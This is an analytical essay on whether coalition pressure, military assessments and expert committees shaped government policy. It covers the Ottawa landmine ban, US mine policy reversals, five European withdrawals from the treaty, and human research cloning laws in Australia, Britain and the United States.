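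The landmine counts for October 1995, April 1996, October 1996, May 1997 and December 1997 are about half a year apart. Treating each interval as one step of the model gives F(0.11) = 0.18, F(0.18) = 0.26, F(0.26) = 0.31 and F(0.31) = 0.63. The first value means that 18 per cent of states had a threshold of 11 per cent or less. Support nearly stopped growing after the signing. Petrova counts eight more signatures in the following twelve months, which makes F(0.63) about 0.67. By March 1999, when the treaty took effect and closed for signature, 133 states had signed, according to UNODA's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*.

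In the seven months before the signing, support rose from 60 states to 122. The model can explain this only if 62 governments, nearly a third of the world's, had thresholds between 26 and 31 per cent, and their attitudes are unlikely to have been so similar. Something else probably moved many of them. Possible causes include the elections in Britain and France, the African conference and, above all, the signing date, because governments that had made up their minds at different times were all counted on the day the treaty opened for signature.

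These numbers also cannot confirm the model, because any rising series of counts will fit some set of thresholds. Monthly steps would have produced different thresholds from half-yearly ones. Testing the model would require establishing governments' thresholds beforehand, or showing that particular states moved soon after the partners they watched most closely. Australia appears to have moved this way, but one case is not enough to estimate F.

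### Was there a tipping point at a third?

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998 that new international norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them. Until then, governments adopt a norm mainly because campaigners at home press them to. Afterwards, many adopt it without such pressure, because it has become what respectable states do. Finnemore and Sikkink placed the tipping point for landmines in May 1997, when 60 states had adopted the norm against them.

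Support did grow faster at the supposed tipping point. The number of supporting states rose by about 2.4 a month between October 1995 and October 1996 and by about 1.4 a month over the next seven months. Then 37 states joined between May and the end of June 1997. But the figure of 97 at the end of June comes from a conference in Brussels that gave governments a declaration to endorse, and such a conference will produce a jump whether or not governments are following one another. Britain and France, which changed their positions at this point, also had strong campaigns at home, so their decisions do not show the change of motive that the theory predicts.

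Other scholars date the change differently. Petrova puts it in April 1996, when 29 states, or 15 per cent, had called for an immediate ban and Canada took the lead. Lemieux begins the cascade that October. Petrova's date has the advantage of matching an identifiable event, since five more states joined the list before the end of the month. But governments were making speeches on mines in Geneva that week, and some would have announced their support anyway. In the threshold model, a tipping point is a level of support below which the process would die out. The number of states calling for a ban rose at every date from August 1994, when it was four, so it gives no evidence of such a level at either 15 or 33 per cent.

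Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, offer a second test of the one-third tipping point. Petrova counts 30 supporters of an international agreement in November 2006, just before Norway started its own process outside the CCW. There were 46 in February 2007 and 65 in May, about a third of all states. If a third were the tipping point, growth should then have sped up, but it slowed. Nineteen states joined in the three months before May, and only 29 more in the nineteen months from then until the signing, when the total reached 94. The one-third rule for predicting when holdouts will give way therefore fits only one of the two treaties.

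Finnemore and Sikkink also argued that some states matter more than others, either because a ban would achieve little without them or because they have moral standing. Britain, France and South Africa fit that description, and all three moved towards a ban in the first half of 1997. This argument explains the jump better than a simple count of states does, but it is less useful for prediction because it is easy to call a state critical once others have followed it.

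### What joining cost, and who stayed out

The most serious objection to crediting coalition pressure is that most signatories gave up little. Bae reports an estimate that states that had not joined by March 1999 held more than 225 million of the world's 250 million stockpiled mines, which leaves the signatories with a tenth at most. Their true share was probably somewhat larger, because members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL figures cited in Global Rift, though some of those belonged to states that joined later. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed outside the treaty.

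Some signatories did have a lot at stake. Italy had been one of the world's main exporters of mines. Angola was emerging from a long civil war in which both sides had laid millions of them. It signed on the second day of the ceremony, according to the Arms Control Association's *Signatories and States Parties to the 1997 Ottawa Landmine Convention* (1999). Its army went on laying mines when the fighting resumed, so its signature is weak evidence of what it was willing to give up. Angola also stood to gain from the treaty, since members undertake to help each other clear mines.

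Having little use for mines helps to explain which governments joined the ban, but not when they joined. Most of them had as little use for mines in 1993 as in 1997, yet in 1993 none had banned them. Between those years, campaigners made mines an issue, and Canada gave governments a treaty and a date for signing it.

Statistical studies support this distinction between which states joined and when they joined, to some extent. Bae compared the 136 states that had signed or joined by March 1999 with the 56 that had not. States were less likely to join if their own territory was threatened, their borders were insecure or they had large numbers of troops stationed abroad. The first two factors mattered more for poor countries, which cannot easily find a substitute for a three-dollar weapon. Respect for civil liberties was not decisive. Bae's thesis does not cover timing, because it looks at all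 the states on one date.

*State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) uses survival analysis to estimate how long states took to ratify the CCW, the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty, taken together, and what shortened or lengthened the wait. Democracies ratified more readily, as did states in regions where many others had ratified. Insecure surroundings delayed or prevented ratification. Karlas points out that campaigners and supporting governments put much the same pressure on every state, so this pressure alone cannot explain why some joined and others did not.

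Karlas's result on democracy seems at odds with Bae's on civil liberties. Bae measured only who had joined within fifteen months of the signing, when many non-democracies had also signed, while Karlas measured ratification over a much longer period. A study of UN votes from 1994 to 2016 also found that democracies were more likely to support limits on conventional weapons, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*.

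The regional result is the best statistical evidence for coalition pressure, since one would expect it if governments watched their neighbours. But neighbours also tend to face the same threats, which could also explain the result. Karlas reduces this problem by including a measure of insecurity, though no such measure captures everything neighbours have in common.

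## Do military assessments decide a government's stance or justify it afterwards?

Military assessments have limited which landmine rules governments would accept, but within those limits politicians have tightened and loosened the rules while the advice changed little. Every incoming American administration since 2001 has rewritten its predecessor's mine policy. In December 2025 the defence secretary listed the conclusions he expected in the same memo that asked the generals for their assessment. It is harder to tell whether military assessments drove the decisions of the five European countries that left the Ottawa Treaty, because Finland's armed forces reported before the government decided, and the war in Ukraine had given every army near Russia new evidence about mines.

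### Rival assessments in the 1990s

The Red Cross convened military experts twice, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. In January 1994, national experts unanimously called anti-personnel mines a legitimate weapon for which they knew no viable alternative. In February 1996, active and retired officers from eight countries unanimously endorsed the conclusions of a study that found little military case for the mines. Mines had hardly changed in between, but the second group attended in a personal capacity, and the Red Cross convened it after coming out for a ban.

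That study, the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), covers 26 conflicts since 1940. Its main author, Patrick Blagden, was a former British Army engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance. He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value in demanding conditions. Armies rarely laid them as their own doctrine required, partly because marking, watching and maintaining a minefield is expensive and puts the army's own troops at risk.

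Deciding a war is a high standard that few infantry weapons would meet. Blagden also worked only from public sources. He believed that no professional military organisation had checked whether mines performed as expected, although the US Army had compiled fifteen volumes on mine warfare in 1972. Biddle (1994), in *The Military Utility of Landmines*, had also examined the question and its implications for arms control at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

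Human Rights Watch obtained the Army's volumes and used them against the Pentagon in *In Its Own Words* (1997). The Army had estimated that nine in ten of the mines and booby traps its troops met in Vietnam were American or contained American parts. These weapons caused a third of all American casualties there. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said that American mines had killed more Americans than enemies.

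In April 1996, fifteen retired American officers published an open letter as a full-page advertisement, asking President Clinton to ban landmines. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They argued that with so many other weapons available, mines were "not essential" and a ban would not make American forces less safe. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, one of the groups behind the campaign against landmines, paid for the advertisement.

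In July 1997, sixteen serving four-star officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of every service, answered with a letter to the Senate opposing a bill that would have stopped new deployments of anti-personnel mines from 2000. Kozaryn (1997), in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, reported for the Pentagon's press service that they supported Clinton's policy of giving up long-lasting "dumb" mines outside Korea. They wanted to keep "smart" mines, which blow themselves up after a set time and go dead when their batteries run out if that fails. Twenty-four retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton in support. Retired officers were therefore on both sides, so their greater freedom to speak doesn't fully explain the split.

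According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Congress a classified report in September 1997 that reportedly estimated casualties would rise by 15 to 35 per cent without mines, depending on the region. In Army simulations and exercises, advanced mines lowered American losses and raised the enemy's by a factor of two. Nobody outside the government could check the casualty figures, because they came from secret war plans.

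These claims conflict less than they appear to, because each side answered the question that suited its own conclusion. If mines would cut a defender's losses by a fifth in the first week of a war, the chiefs would be right that a ban leads to more deaths. Blagden could still be right that mines have never decided a war, and the retired officers might be right that other weapons could achieve most of the same effect.

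Combat did little to settle whether self-destructing mines were useful. In 1991 American forces scattered about 118,000 of them in Kuwait and Iraq. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, later examined the results. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes mines, the Pentagon gave the auditors no data showing that the mines had caused enemy casualties, destroyed equipment or restricted the enemy's movement. The Pentagon may not have collected any. American commanders had been reluctant to use the mines because the mines hampered their own advance and could injure their own troops.

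Later studies kept disagreeing, but mostly about smart mines. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Mark Perry* (2021), a study by that military research organisation concluded that giving up all dumb mines, even anti-tank ones, made operational sense and might reduce American casualties. For the scatterable mines that make up most of the American stock, it recommended only that the United States study the consequences of a ban, perhaps on condition that other big producers joined. *Battlefield Utility of Antipersonnel Landmines and Proposed Alternatives*, a simulation study for the Pentagon and a NATO working group, supported the chiefs' position, arguing that having or lacking anti-personnel mines had made a critical difference in many battles.

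### The Korea argument

The strongest case for mines concerned Korea. Troxell (2000) sets it out in *Landmines*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. Seoul lies 27 miles south of the border, so the defenders have little ground to give up. North Korea had about a million active-duty soldiers. Its infantry would attack first, on foot through hilly country, to break the front line and clear obstacles for the tanks behind them. Minefields would slow the infantry and hold them under fire while reinforcements arrived. Troxell cites a study estimating that mines make a defender's other weapons 1.5 to 2.5 times as effective.

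Campaigners replied that the war would not go this way. Jody Williams of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines expected American and South Korean forces to strike deep into North Korea instead of waiting at the border. James Hollingsworth, a former commander of American troops in Korea, said mines were of "minimal" use to those troops and thought they got in the way of a mobile army. Troxell thought such critics were generalising from the Gulf War, a short campaign in open desert.

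Troxell argues that the Korean exception should become the rule because American troops might face a similar infantry fight elsewhere. The evidence for Korea does not support going that far, because the case for mines there depends on a short distance, a known line of attack and a defender who stays put. American forces have seldom fought under those conditions since 1953.

### American policy since 1996

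Clinton's policy of May 1996 ended the use of dumb mines everywhere except Korea, allowed smart ones until a worldwide ban took effect, and committed the United States to seeking such a ban. The Joint Chiefs could accept this, and in his *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative* (1996) Clinton thanked them for their help.

In September 1997, negotiators in Oslo refused the exceptions the United States wanted in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. To sign, the United States would have had to give up nearly all its self-destructing anti-tank mines as well, because they came packaged with anti-personnel mines. Clinton declined, saying that he would not send soldiers abroad without making them as secure as he could. A directive of June 1998 promised that the United States would sign by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives. The Pentagon had to develop the alternatives and judge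 whether they were good enough, which gave it a large say in whether the United States would ever join. Troxell argued that nothing could be both suitable for the Army and legal under the treaty in the foreseeable future.

Since then each new administration has changed the policy. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) and, for 2025, from the Pentagon's memo. The lags are counted in full months from inauguration.

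| New policy | President | Lag | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Bush, Republican | 37 | Drops the goal of joining the treaty; ends all use of dumb mines after 2010 |
| June 2014 | Obama, Democrat | 65 | Ends production and purchase; restores the goal of joining |
| January 2020 | Trump, Republican | 36 | Allows smart mines anywhere in the world |
| June 2022 | Biden, Democrat | 17 | Limits use to Korea again; bans exports |
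| December 2025 | Trump, Republican | 10 | Allows smart mines anywhere again; ends destruction of usable stocks |

The US position on joining a total ban has moved roughly between 2 and 0 on the position scale, rising under Democrats and falling under Republicans. The United States has remained bound by the CCW's weaker mines protocol since ratifying it in May 1999.

All five changes went in the direction expected of the president's party. But every new president since 1993 has come from the opposite party to the one before, so we can't tell from the record whether presidents were following their party's settled view of mines or habitually undoing a predecessor's work. The median lag is 36 months, and it has shrunk with each change since 2014. Drafting may have become quicker because officials can reuse old texts. For example, the 2025 policy repeats the 2020 policy's exact words in allowing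 regional commanders to use smart mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".

Obama's long delay came despite strong support in the Senate. In May 2010, 68 senators signed a letter backing the Mine Ban Treaty, one more than the number needed to approve it. The treaty's conference schedule seems to have influenced the timing. The administration was discussing its review during the treaty's conference in Cartagena in late 2009, when Common Dreams (2009) carried a statement by American campaigners. Just Security noted that the administration announced the review's first results on the last day of the next such conference, in Mozambique in June 2014.

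If military assessments drove these changes, each change should have followed a new assessment. The Obama administration restricted mines in June 2014 and only then commissioned a Pentagon study of one of the central questions, what the alternatives were and what giving up mines altogether would mean. Biden's decision in 2022 followed a review of more than a year, but the senior Republicans on four congressional committees then asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to assess the effect of eliminating the stockpile. They evidently did not think the review had answered that question.

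The Pentagon gave a military reason in 2020, according to Human Rights Watch. It said the "strategic environment has changed" since 2014 because the United States now had to prepare for powerful opponents such as Russia and China. This was a reasonable argument for a new assessment, but it can't explain why Biden restored the limits in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the danger the Pentagon had cited was even more obvious.

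The best evidence on this question is a memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). He gave the Joint Chiefs 45 days to identify what American forces lacked for blocking ground, and gave officials 90 days to recommend a policy on mines. The memo also listed what he expected that policy to contain, including no geographic limits and authority for commanders to use mines, and an interim policy with both features took effect at once. The generals may well have agreed, but their assessment can't have produced a position that Hegseth had already put into force.

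The Pentagon does not seem to have published a final policy since the 90 days ran out, so the interim policy presumably still applies. In March 2026 weapons experts reported that American aircraft had dropped scatterable mines near Shiraz in Iran, according to FCNL. These were anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa Treaty does not ban.

Military judgement still had some influence. No Democratic president gave up the right to use mines in Korea, and no Republican president brought back dumb mines. The serving chiefs had been clearest on these two points in 1997, when they insisted on keeping the right to use mines in Korea and accepted the loss of dumb mines elsewhere. Presidents changed the policy only on the remaining questions, which mostly concerned smart mines outside Korea.

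Even on Korea, the United States has kept its position while changing its reasons. In 1997 the administration said it needed its own mines to protect Seoul. South Korea has since taken over the minefields along the border, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that they no longer prevent the United States from joining the mine ban treaty. In 2022 a State Department official cited a different obstacle, that treaty members may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to use mines, so membership would stop American forces from helping South Korea with its own. This legal objection is serious, but the government kept its position after its first reason had weakened, so that reason was probably not the whole explanation.

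Presidents' reversals on anti-personnel mines have also changed very little on the ground, because commanders rarely want the mines. The United States last used them on any scale in 1991, and since then it has admitted to using only one, in Afghanistan in 2002. It last made them in 1997. Its stock fell from about 10.4 million in 2002 to about 3 million in 2014, and the rest will become unusable by the early 2030s as the batteries decay. In 2020 officials said that they had no immediate need to restart production. Once the stock expires, a government that wants smart mines will have to pay for new ones.

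### Did officials trap themselves with their own words?

Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* explains Obama's landmine policy without relying on the military changing its mind. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept pointing out the gap between what American officials said about the harm mines do and what the government did. To deflect the criticism, successive administrations accepted more of the campaigners' description of the problem without accepting the treaty. Having said that mines were a humanitarian problem, officials had to look for alternatives and adjust doctrine, training and purchases. Each adjustment left their successors with fewer options, and by 2014 the United States had effectively abandoned the weapon despite long-standing military opposition to a ban.

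The record up to 2014 fits this well. Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines in 1994, which made it awkward to refuse to sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and helps explain his 1998 promise to sign by 2006 if the United States found suitable alternatives. The United States spent about $2 billion over more than twenty years on weapons that could replace mines. The Army redesigned one of them, a networked munition called Spider, so that a soldier has to set it off, which makes it legal under the treaty.

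Officials could take back their words, as the Trump administration did in 2020 and 2025. Germany, France and others expressed concern in 2020, and several senators objected, but this did not prevent the second reversal. If criticism for inconsistency held American policy in place, it did so only under administrations that cared about such criticism.

Part of Bower's argument still holds, because the 2025 interim policy keeps the commitment not to use dumb mines and requires smart ones to destroy themselves within 30 days, which in some respects is stricter than the CCW protocol. Hegseth also justified smart mines by their lower risk to civilians, so he was still arguing by the standard campaigners had set. But low military value could explain the same restraint, since the chiefs had accepted the loss of dumb mines and commanders had avoided smart ones in the Gulf. A decision to buy new anti-personnel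 mines in quantity would be strong evidence against Bower's account, which depends on habits of doctrine and procurement outlasting any one president.

### Why five European countries left the treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had more at stake than the United States, since all five border Russia. Lithuania and Poland border it only at Kaliningrad, but they also border Russia's ally Belarus. The war in Ukraine had also shown that mines could matter in a European war. When the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russian soldiers were now advancing on foot to prepare the way for vehicles. Anti-personnel mines are most useful against this kind of attack, which Troxell had expected in Korea.

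Finland's Defence Forces reported to the government before it decided, on 1 April 2025, to prepare for withdrawal. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs said the decision was based on that report and on work by officials in the defence and foreign ministries. The government sent its proposal to Parliament on 28 May. Parliament approved it in June by 157 votes to 18, and President Alexander Stubb gave the final consent.

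The military explanation predicts this order of events, and none of the five American reversals supports it as clearly. But politicians and former officials were already campaigning for withdrawal before the government decided, and the government had an interest in presenting its choice as expert advice. The published record also does not show whether the Defence Forces had changed their view of mines or were repeating an old one to a government now ready to listen.

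In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*, Stubb gave the threat to Finland as the reason for leaving the treaty. He said Finland faced no imminent attack, but it had a long border with a country outside the treaty and had seen how Russia fought. That reasoning concerns what Finland might need years from now. Finland could have made the same argument in 2022, but it stayed in the treaty for three more years, during which it also gained NATO's protection.

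Finland's actions since then suggest that it does value the weapon. When the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, the government had only begun to plan for bringing mines back, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs (*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). By October 2026 it planned to acquire one million, according to Overton (2026), *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. A government that wanted only to send Russia a signal would not need so many. Stubb promised that Finland would keep all its mines in storage in peacetime. Poland went further in December 2025, when it said that it would make mines, place them on its eastern border and possibly export them to Ukraine, according to Common Dreams.

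The last known public advice from the armed forces in Estonia and Latvia was to stay in the treaty. Estonia's forces gave that advice only three months before the ministers recommended leaving in March 2025. The commanders may have changed their minds in private, but it is hard to name a battlefield event that winter that would have persuaded them. The changes were political. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and gave Europeans new reasons to doubt American protection, and the four governments on NATO's eastern edge began to act together. In these two countries, at least, ministers probably moved first, and they cited a threat their armed forces had already taken into account.

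Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty, so having Russia as a neighbour was not enough to make a government leave. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that if committed countries weakened the ban, warring groups elsewhere would find it easier to use mines. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long, so the two armies had good reason to value mines differently. Norway had also hosted the conference that wrote the treaty, and leaving would have damaged its reputation. The comparison does not show whether the military difference or Norway's reputation mattered more.

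Ukraine is the clearest case of military need coming first. It accepted American anti-personnel mines in November 2024 but did not declare that it was suspending the treaty until July 2025, so its official stance changed eight months after its army's practice. The treaty's wartime clause kept it from simply leaving. According to Abramson, the other members rejected the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and stated that the treaty does not allow it. They expressed "regret" about the five countries that had left lawfully. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

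The fighting in Ukraine has not settled whether mines are useful to other armies. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, argued that land warfare had changed radically and that the United States faces no threat against which mines are useful on balance. Finland and Poland, which would be defending their own territory, have concluded that mines are useful to them. The harm from wider use is easier to measure. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

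## Did expert committees change governments' minds about human cloning?

In Britain and Australia, parliaments allowed scientists to clone human embryos for research after expert committees had recommended it. The Australian cabinet rejected the advice, and the law changed only because the Prime Minister gave in to his own backbenchers and allowed a free vote. In the United States, two presidents appointed bioethics commissions, but Congress enacted neither commission's proposals. Cloning is a good test of whether expert advice changes policy because the military had no stake in it. Governments at the UN agreed that nobody should clone a baby but could not agree on a treaty against it.

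Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin the same way. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its genes, and puts in the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes a hollow ball of cells, or blastocyst, in about five days. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the blastocyst in a woman's uterus, hoping for a baby with almost the same genes as the person who supplied the body cell. In research cloning, scientists take the blastocyst apart and grow stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. They hoped to make replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept, and to study diseases in the laboratory.

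Governments objected to reproductive cloning partly because it was dangerous. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult, was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Research cloning divided governments because they disagreed about the moral status of a blastocyst. Opponents, including the Vatican and the Bush administration, saw it as a human life created in order to be destroyed. Supporters thought that a ball of cells that would never enter a womb mattered less than the patients it might help. Opponents also argued that better techniques for research cloning would help anyone who wanted to clone a baby, and that the research needed large numbers of eggs, which women can supply only through hormone injections and an invasive procedure.

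### The first responses to Dolly

Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly's birth in February 1997. President Clinton immediately gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, 90 days to advise him on cloning. On 4 March, without waiting for its answer, he barred federal funding for cloning human beings. In June the commission called for a law against any attempt to create a child by cloning, mainly because of the risk to the child. It proposed that the law expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines, but it did not pass. A rival Republican bill, which would have banned research cloning as well, stalled in the Senate in February 1998.

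Clinton had acted against reproductive cloning three months before the commission reported, so it cannot have persuaded him to oppose it. The commission did influence the details of the bill, such as the expiry date.

International organisations also acted quickly. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration in November 1997 that called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another. According to *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006), the protocol left each country to define "human being", which allowed governments that disagreed about research cloning to accept the same text.

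### How Australia banned research cloning and then allowed it

In 2001, a committee of the Australian House of Representatives recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a three-year moratorium on research cloning, after which Parliament should reconsider the question. In April 2002 the Prime Minister, John Howard, and the heads of the state governments agreed to ban both kinds but to let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment. Howard introduced the bill himself that June. Sherd (2007), in *Human Cloning Bill 2002*, counts only seven bills that he presented personally after 1996, so he clearly considered it important.

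Members split the bill in two so that they could vote separately on cloning and on leftover embryos. The ban on cloning passed both chambers without a recorded vote, as McKeown, Lundie and Woods (2008) note in *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996*. Recorded votes take place only when members ask for one, so a few members may have disagreed with the ban, but nobody was prepared to ask for a count over research cloning in 2002.

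Both new laws required an independent review. The responsible minister would choose the reviewers with the agreement of every state, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee (2006). In June 2005 the minister for ageing, Julie Bishop, appointed six people, led by John Lockhart, a former Federal Court judge. They had six months, during which they held hearings around the country and received 1,035 written submissions, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. On 19 December 2005 they delivered 54 unanimous recommendations.

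The Legislation Review Committee (2005) held that the greater an activity's potential benefit, the stronger and more widely shared the ethical objections must be to justify making it a crime. The committee also argued that Australian law already accepted that fertility clinics create embryos that will be destroyed, so forbidding scientists to do the same with cloned embryos would put the treatment of infertility above the treatment of other diseases.

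The members admitted that a cloned embryo is a human embryo and could become a person if a doctor placed it in a womb. But they regarded one made for research as "a cellular extension of the original subject" and thought it mattered mainly for the treatments it might lead to. They recommended that scientists be allowed to create cloned embryos under licence, provided they destroyed them within 14 days and never implanted them. Reproductive cloning would remain a crime.

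The consistency argument had a weak point. The members wanted to keep the ban on creating embryos for research by fertilising an egg with sperm, because many Australians see fertilisation as the start of a human life. But many opponents of cloning believed that an embryo's origin does not affect its moral status, and on that view cloned and fertilised embryos should be treated alike.

On 23 June 2006 Howard announced that the government was "not disposed to make any changes" to the 2002 laws. In July the state governments failed to agree on the recommendations, and some reserved the right to change their own laws. In early August Howard ruled out a change again, saying that "the clear view of cabinet is the status quo". Just over a week later, facing a revolt by Liberal backbenchers, he agreed to a free vote, in which members do not have to vote with their party.

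He kept arguing, and on 31 August he released a report his department had ordered from a consulting firm. The bioethics newsletter BioEdge wrote that the firm had been asked to judge whether science had advanced enough to justify changing the law.

Kay Patterson, a Liberal senator, introduced the bill that eventually passed. As health minister in 2002, she had steered the cloning ban through the Senate. As introduced, her bill covered every Lockhart recommendation that needed legislation, but senators removed the most controversial one during the debate. It would have let scientists use animal eggs for cloning because human eggs were scarce. The Senate passed the bill on 7 November by 34 votes to 32, and the House approved it in principle on 6 December by 82 to 62. Howard voted against it, as did Kevin Rudd, who had become leader of the Labor opposition that week.

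McKeown and colleagues' table compares the 2006 votes on research cloning with the 2002 votes on research using leftover embryos, broken down by party and sex. The House figures are for the second reading, when members vote on a bill's principle, and the Senate figures are for the third and final reading.

| Vote (for–against) | All | Labor | Liberal | Nationals | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
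| House 2002, leftover embryos | 103–36 | 53–7 | 44–20 | 6–6 | 29–5 | 74–31 |
| House 2006, research cloning | 82–62 | 43–16 | 38–32 | 1–11 | 28–9 | 54–53 |
| Senate 2002, leftover embryos | 45–26 | 20–8 | 16–11 | 0–3 | 20–3 | 25–23 |
| Senate 2006, research cloning | 34–32 | 17–8 | 10–20 | 0–3 | 20–4 | 14–28 |

Support was lower in 2006 because the bill raised a harder question, whether scientists should be allowed to create embryos in order to use them. Men accounted for most of the lost votes in both chambers. In the Senate, women supported research cloning almost as strongly as they had supported research on leftover embryos, while men voted two to one against it. Ross, Dodds and Ankeny (2009) conclude in *A Matter of Conscience* that the bill appears to have passed only because there were enough women in Parliament. Party explains some of the difference, since the Greens and the Democrats,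 who all voted for the bill, had a high share of women. But Liberal senators also split by sex. Across three free votes between 2002 and 2006, two on embryos and one on who should approve the abortion drug RU486, Liberal women in the Senate cast 87 per cent of their votes in favour, compared with 32 per cent for Liberal men.

The free vote was decisive. If all Labor members of parliament had voted for the bill and all Liberal and National members had followed the cabinet, it would have failed by 32 to 34 in the Senate and by 59 to 85 in the House.

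The Lockhart members supplied a detailed proposal and forced the government to respond to it, but they did not convince Prime Minister John Howard or his cabinet. Howard explained his vote by saying, "I don't think the science has shifted enough", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Public opinion doesn't explain the change either, since polls found 55 per cent support for research cloning in 2001 and 58 per cent in November 2006, although the questions were not identical.

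### Were the Lockhart members misled by a fraud?

In 2004 and 2005 a South Korean scientist, Hwang Woo Suk, reported that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. On 23 December 2005, four days after the Lockhart committee delivered its report, investigators at his university announced that he had fabricated the 2005 results. In January 2006 they reached the same conclusion about the 2004 results. No other laboratory had made stem cells in this way, so no evidence remained that the method worked in humans.

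Opponents told the Senate inquiry in October 2006 that the discrediting of Hwang's work undermined the Lockhart committee's recommendations. John Martin, a professor at Melbourne University, said that Hwang's was the only scientific evidence that had impressed the committee. The campaign group Do No Harm asked why the committee had not withdrawn and corrected its report. Peter Schofield, a committee member, replied that there had been "no single linchpin study" and that rumours about the Korean work were already circulating, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *The case against* (2006).

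Schofield's answer is only partly convincing. Neither the consistency argument nor the hope that research might one day produce treatments depended on Hwang. But the members had also written that a total ban may be justified where an activity's benefits "are not yet established". By that standard, the exposure of the fraud strengthened the case for keeping the ban, and the members should have addressed it publicly.

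But the fraud cannot explain the votes. It had been public for more than ten months when the Senate voted, and opponents had raised it repeatedly. Members who voted for research cloning knew that nobody had yet made it work.

Opponents also had a better scientific argument, which attracted less attention. In August 2006 Japanese researchers reported that they had turned adult mouse cells into cells resembling embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. Several witnesses told the Senate inquiry that this could make cloning unnecessary, and they were largely right. Laboratories did the same with human cells in 2007, and most researchers who wanted cells matched to a patient used this method, which needs neither eggs nor embryos. Scientists did not make stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013.

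Critics also complained that the minister and the states had stacked the committee. They quoted statements supporting research cloning that some members had made before 2002, and pointed out that no member was a stem cell specialist. They objected that the members had cited a favourable opinion poll and left out two unfavourable surveys. They asked why the members had not used any of the three relevant reports by the US President's Council on Bioethics. Loane Skene, the deputy chair, answered that six months had left no time for a very extensive study of other countries. The earlier statements make the six members' unanimity less impressive, though they don't prove that the members ignored the evidence.

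### Britain and the United States

Britain had allowed research on embryos since 1990, under a law based largely on the advice of a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The law limited the research to a few purposes, mostly to do with fertility and inherited disease. It also let ministers add purposes by regulation, which needed only one vote in each house of Parliament.

In December 1998 two advisory bodies recommended using this power to allow research into treatments for other diseases. Ministers wanted more evidence, and in 1999 they set up another expert group under Liam Donaldson, the government's chief medical officer. In August 2000 Donaldson's group made much the same recommendation. It said scientists should be allowed to study serious diseases using embryos, including cloned ones, and that reproductive cloning should remain illegal.

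This time the government accepted the advice and offered a free vote. The House of Commons approved the new regulations in December by 366 votes to 174, and they took effect in January 2001 after the House of Lords agreed. Ministers had received similar advice twice and acted only the second time, so the content of the advice can't have been the only thing that persuaded them. Donaldson's group probably gave them medical authority for something they were already inclined to do.

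After the regulations, opponents of research cloning went to court, arguing that the 1990 law covered only embryos made by fertilisation. A judge agreed in November 2001, which meant no law prevented anyone from implanting a cloned embryo in a woman. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks. The bill did not cover research, so members who disagreed about it could still act quickly.

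The US House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001 to ban human cloning for both reproduction and research (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Members had first rejected an exemption for research, by 249 to 178. The House voted before a National Academy of Sciences panel had finished examining human cloning, according to Relias Media's *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet*. In January 2002, the panel recommended banning only reproductive cloning.

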